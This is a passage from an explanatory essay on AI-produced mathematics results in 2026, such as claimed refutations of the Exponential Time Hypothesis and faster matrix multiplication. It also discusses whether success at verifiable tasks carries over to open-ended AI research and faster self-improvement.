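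OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, and that its results covered 90 problems on a list of the 500 most important open problems. The model proved the unique games conjecture, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove for as long as her husband had known her.

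Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required answers for three of the choices and is met if at least one of the three matches. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn).

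*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose number of steps is 2 raised to an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, the number of choices in the puzzle. If the exponent were √n, for instance, a puzzle with 10,000 choices would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms it.

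The refutation overturned an assumption behind hundreds of studies but did not make any computer faster. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 choices or conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thought the refutation could allow much more efficient computing in many areas.

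Another of OpenAI's October results could eventually speed up AI itself. Most of the computing in AI models consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Multiplying two n × n grids takes about n³ steps by the school method, and the new result lowers the exponent to 2.25, from a previous record of about 2.37. For n = 10,000, n³ is 1,000 times as large as n^2.25. But the formula omits a constant multiplier, which can be enormous, and Mowshowitz quotes a comment that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

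AI has already made more modest, practical improvements. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 system that found faster ways to multiply grids of numbers and improved circuit designs in production chips. The loop that Good described therefore exists in a weak form, though the most impressive mathematics of 2026 has so far contributed little to it.

### Whether success at mathematics carries over

Mathematics suits AI because answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes without a person judging each attempt. Kapoor and colleagues think this makes mathematics a poor guide to other work. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Epoch's study of real work found similar weaknesses. These weaknesses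 matter for Good's argument because improving AI takes open-ended research.

Even within mathematics, AI has been shown to outperform people mainly at solving problems that people chose. Mowshowitz notes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, which means deciding what might be true and worth proving.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had developed this view and compared AI with electricity and the internet. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. If discovery took three years and trials took seven, instant discovery would still leave a seven-year wait. Kapoor and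 colleagues don't treat this limit as permanent, and want to know whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators could work faster.

The best reply is that tasks don't stay out of AI's reach just because they are hard to check. According to Mint, people recently expected mathematics to be one of the last fields AI would transform. A finished proof can be checked, but the work of finding it is much harder to check. The model had to choose an approach and recognise dead ends, which are also part of open-ended research. Many of the October manuscripts had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them, yet OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 soon afterwards, so the model could evidently judge most of its own arguments without a formal checker.

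Genewein and colleagues' point about bottlenecks strengthens the reply, because companies will have more to gain from automating the remaining work as checkable work becomes cheap. But companies can have a strong incentive to automate something without knowing how. They had good reason to want self-driving cars in 2017, and the cars still took years to improve. Checking a proof also differs from judging whether a question is worth asking, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof but often disagree about what is interesting.

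The rejected papers are good evidence that a gap exists now, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take at least two rounds of the same test, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve. Impagliazzo expected AI to take over most of the solving in computer science and leave people to verify and explain the results, perhaps only until next year. An accepted paper in the next round would be more useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion than another few hundred proofs.
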